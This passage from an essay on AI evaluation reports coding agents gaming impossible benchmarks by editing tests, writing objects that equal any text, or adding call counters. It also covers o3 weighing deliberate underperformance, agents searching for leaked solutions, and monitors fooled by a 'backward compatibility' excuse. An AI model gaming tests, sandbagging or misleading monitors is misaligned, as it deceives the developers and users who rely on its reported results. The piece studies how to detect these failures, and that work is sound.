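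Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, doing so in more than 79% of the conflicting SWE-bench cases, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. GPT-5 once wrote a class whose objects counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory comparisons both succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once added a counter so that a function would return a different answer the second time it ran.

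Rates also depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the agent had another way out:

| Conflicting tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, loose instructions | over 85% | over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench, strict instructions and an option to hand the task to a person | 9% | 12% |

The option to hand over reduced the exploit rate much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero for the models tested but also lowered scores on the original benchmark. Making the tests read-only restored most of the lost performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but it didn't prevent the other exploit methods. Allowing multiple submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate across all the models on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also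 raised the average exploit rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

Surprisingly, models exploited altered easy tasks more often than altered hard ones. The researchers suggest that even a shortcut may require understanding the code, which takes longer in a difficult project.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates don't carry over to ordinary tasks, where an honest solution is available. A test like this is more useful for comparing versions of a model, and it needs few tasks because honest work never passes. If one version exploits 1% of impossible tasks, a developer who runs 100 of them expects one pass, and would see five or more in only about one of every 300 runs of 100 tasks. Five passes from the next version would be good evidence that the rate had gone up.

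ImpossibleBench would not have caught the exploit behind the sudden jump in Poolside's score. That model copied existing fixes, and the original fix fails all the altered SWE-bench tests. A developer has to know roughly what kind of exploit to expect before building a metric that detects it.

### Failures that someone had to name first

One line of code can count mentions of goblins, flag Thai characters in an English reply (which one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs produced), or compute the share of English words in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning. It was easy to say after each of these failures that the developer should have been counting, but nobody had a reason beforehand to count that particular thing instead of thousands of others.

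Could a developer count everything? Suppose that a company compares the frequency of 50,000 words in a million replies from each of two versions. At the usual 5% significance level, about 2,500 words will seem to have changed by chance. It can demand much stronger evidence, such as a difference of five standard errors, which chance would produce for almost none of the 50,000. If "goblin" appeared in 100 replies from the old version and rose by 175%, to 275, the difference would be

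(275 − 100)/√(275 + 100) ≈ 9 standard errors

and the word would pass even the strict test.

But the scan would also list many other real changes, such as new product names, people in the news and harmless shifts in style. Someone who didn't read the replies would have no more reason to suspect "goblin" than the rest. The scan would make the habit easier to find, but a person would still have to decide that it was a fault.

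A detector built after someone identifies a failure may cover only its most visible symptom. The Anthropic bug that produced Thai characters also caused syntax errors, which a count of Thai characters would have missed. The count would also have to exclude responses to people who asked for a translation into Thai.

### Rollouts that end in the same result

Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly. No answer key can distinguish this rollout from that of an agent that never considered deception, because the answers are the same. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned about deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities before answering honestly. In another case they cite, o3 looked for a leaked solution and didn't find one, which no answer key could reveal either.

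This class of failures is smaller than it first appears. If an agent fixes a bug but also deletes a customer's backups, the tests may pass, but a grader that inspected the whole machine could catch the deletion. That failure belongs with those caused by narrow test sets. The evidence has to come from the record of what happened only when the rollout leaves everything in the same state as it would have without the failure.

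Evaluators can still get a number from that record. The MiMo-V2-Flash developers, for example, counted history searches, including those that found nothing. For a model whose record also looks innocent, evaluators can try to create a situation in which the two kinds of model behave differently. Højmark and colleagues did this for reward-seeking with their two sets of invented documents. Once such an experiment exists, the failure belongs to the class in which a second score was missing.

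### What 200 more checks would cost

If every past failure gets its own metric, a developer may soon have hundreds. Suppose that 200 independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm on a healthy model. The expected number of false alarms is

200 × 0.05 = 10

and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 28,000. The number will usually be somewhere between 4 and 16, so a real failure that sets off one more alarm won't stand out in the total. If each alarm takes half a day to investigate, a healthy release costs about a week of somebody's time. People who go through this at every release may start to ignore the alarms.

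The developer can make each check stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole set near 5%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.025%. Detecting the same real difference with 80% probability would then take about 2.6 times as many answers.

Repeating only the checks that raised an alarm, on fresh prompts, takes less work. Of ten false alarms, an average of 0.5 would recur, but a real failure with an 80% chance of being caught by each test has only a 64% chance of being caught by both. A larger second test reduces this loss.

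Training on the new metric creates another problem. Suppose a classifier recognises only open praise, and the model is penalised for whatever it flags. The model may become more honest, or it may learn to agree with users without praising them, and the score improves either way. Different tests of sycophancy are only weakly related, so a good result on the trained one would be weak evidence about the others. The developer should keep at least one test out of training, and preferably also out of the choice between candidate versions, since that choice also favours versions whose errors the test happens to miss.

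### Trying a metric on known good and bad versions

Before adding a metric, a developer can back-test it, which means running it on old versions or outputs whose quality is already known from other evidence. The developer should fix the threshold for an alarm first, then count both the bad versions it misses and the good ones it flags. An invented back-test might give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
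|---|---|---|
| 5 versions known to be bad | 4 | 1 |
| 40 versions known to be good | 6 | 34 |

The metric caught 80% of the bad versions and raised a false alarm on 15% of the good ones. If one future release in 20 is bad, then out of 100 releases it will flag about 4 of the 5 bad ones and 14 of the 95 good ones, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a day of blind reading, but not if it automatically cancels a launch. The 80% figure comes from only five bad versions, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 96%.

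Catching the failure that inspired a metric shouldn't count as a success, since the metric was made to fit that failure. If a sycophancy test was inspired by the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew, it would be more informative to run it on GG, the milder version that OpenAI restored, and on some versions that nobody complained about.

Published back-tests often leave out false alarms. After the caching bug, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 and could see the related code, but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and a reviewer that objected to every change would have found it too. Adler's test of OpenAI's classifiers on the Brooks conversation also leaves out false alarms. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes a more balanced plan, in which the developers of a chatbot stress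 test intend to check its scoring on documented cases of harm, obviously bad replies and obviously appropriate ones.

Zhong and colleagues counted both errors when they tested LLM judges as monitors for cheating. They used 2,371 transcripts of agents passing impossible SWE-bench tasks, which were therefore known exploits, and 2,300 of agents passing the ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% of the exploits and Claude Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%. On the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks, the monitors detected 86% to 89%. In one miss, the monitor accepted an agent's claim that code contradicting the task was there for "backward compatibility".

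The false alarms were harder to count because, when the researchers read some of the flagged transcripts from the ordinary benchmark, most turned out to be real cheating. The share that the monitors flagged is therefore only an upper limit on their false-alarm rate. A "known good" version of a model can also have real failures that get counted as false alarms, if it is considered good only because nobody has looked closely.

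### Would well-specified benchmarks be enough?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to examine transcripts because, as tasks get longer, even the most careful benchmark designers cannot foresee every shortcut. Some people conclude instead from failures like these that benchmarks just need better design. Kirgis and colleagues grant that, in theory, nobody would need to read transcripts if a benchmark were properly specified and implemented without faults.

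The case for better benchmarks is strong when a test already existed or the test set was too narrow. OpenAI could have run a sycophancy test without reading any transcripts first, and a broader set of coding evaluations revealed the fault in Anthropic's length limit. Better reporting would also fix many of the wrong averages.

The two sides disagree about cases where the benchmark lacked a second score that could have exposed the failure. Hidden tests work against hard-coded answers because designers have known about hard-coding for years. But when the developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next removed the known leaks, their agents found new ones, as Kirgis and colleagues would expect. Failures nobody has named are even harder for the benchmark side, since designers can't specify a check for something that hasn't occurred to anyone. And where the results are identical, a better metric can't reveal the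 failure unless it grades the transcript, which would mean accepting that results alone are not enough.

Critics object that reading long transcripts requires LLM judges, which themselves have to be evaluated, and that the money might be better spent on more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task, and that a judge has to read each transcript only a few times. Their answer is reasonable but doesn't fully meet the objections, because the monitors in the ImpossibleBench study missed at least 35% of the exploits on SWE-bench tasks.

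Evaluation transcripts also show only what happened in the evaluation. If no test session sat idle for an hour, even the most careful reader would have found nothing wrong with Claude Code's caching. Users found both that fault and GPT-4o's flattery.

In practice, running tests and reading transcripts can improve each other. Kirgis and colleagues found the 25 faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline by reading transcripts, and the obvious use for that list is to repair the benchmark. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably run the existing tests first, then read transcripts for failures the tests missed, and turn recurring ones into new tests.

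### The main cases, sorted

The last column of this table is a judgement about how much the developer could have known in advance.

| Case | What would have caught it | How much is hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Test not run | Little; OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy and tests were public, though a single test might have missed it |
| Allan Brooks's conversation | Test not run | Little, if OpenAI had working classifiers as Adler says |
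| Claude Code's length limit | Narrow test set | Some; broad testing was an obvious precaution, but nobody knew which evaluation would drop |
| Fixes that pass tests but fail review | Narrow test set | Little; maintainers have always looked at more than test results |
| Claude Code's caching bug | Wrong average, probably | A good deal; someone had to think of idle sessions |
| Chest X-rays without drains | Wrong average | A good deal; nobody had labelled the drains |
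| Sakana AI's speedups | Wrong average or missing second score | Little; a hundredfold gain invites a check |
| Poolside's jump on SWE-Bench Pro | Missing second score | None; the team compared other benchmarks and caught it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Missing second score | None; METR detected the cheating but had no sound replacement for the lost measurement |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Unnamed failure | Nearly all |
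| Stray Thai characters in Claude's answers | Unnamed failure | Most |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixed languages | Unnamed failure | Some; readable reasoning was a foreseeable need, but this symptom was less so |
| o3 considering underperformance, then answering honestly | Identical results | None; no score of the answer could show it |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | No new metric; the tests had shown the drop | Most; Anthropic learned from complaints how much users minded |
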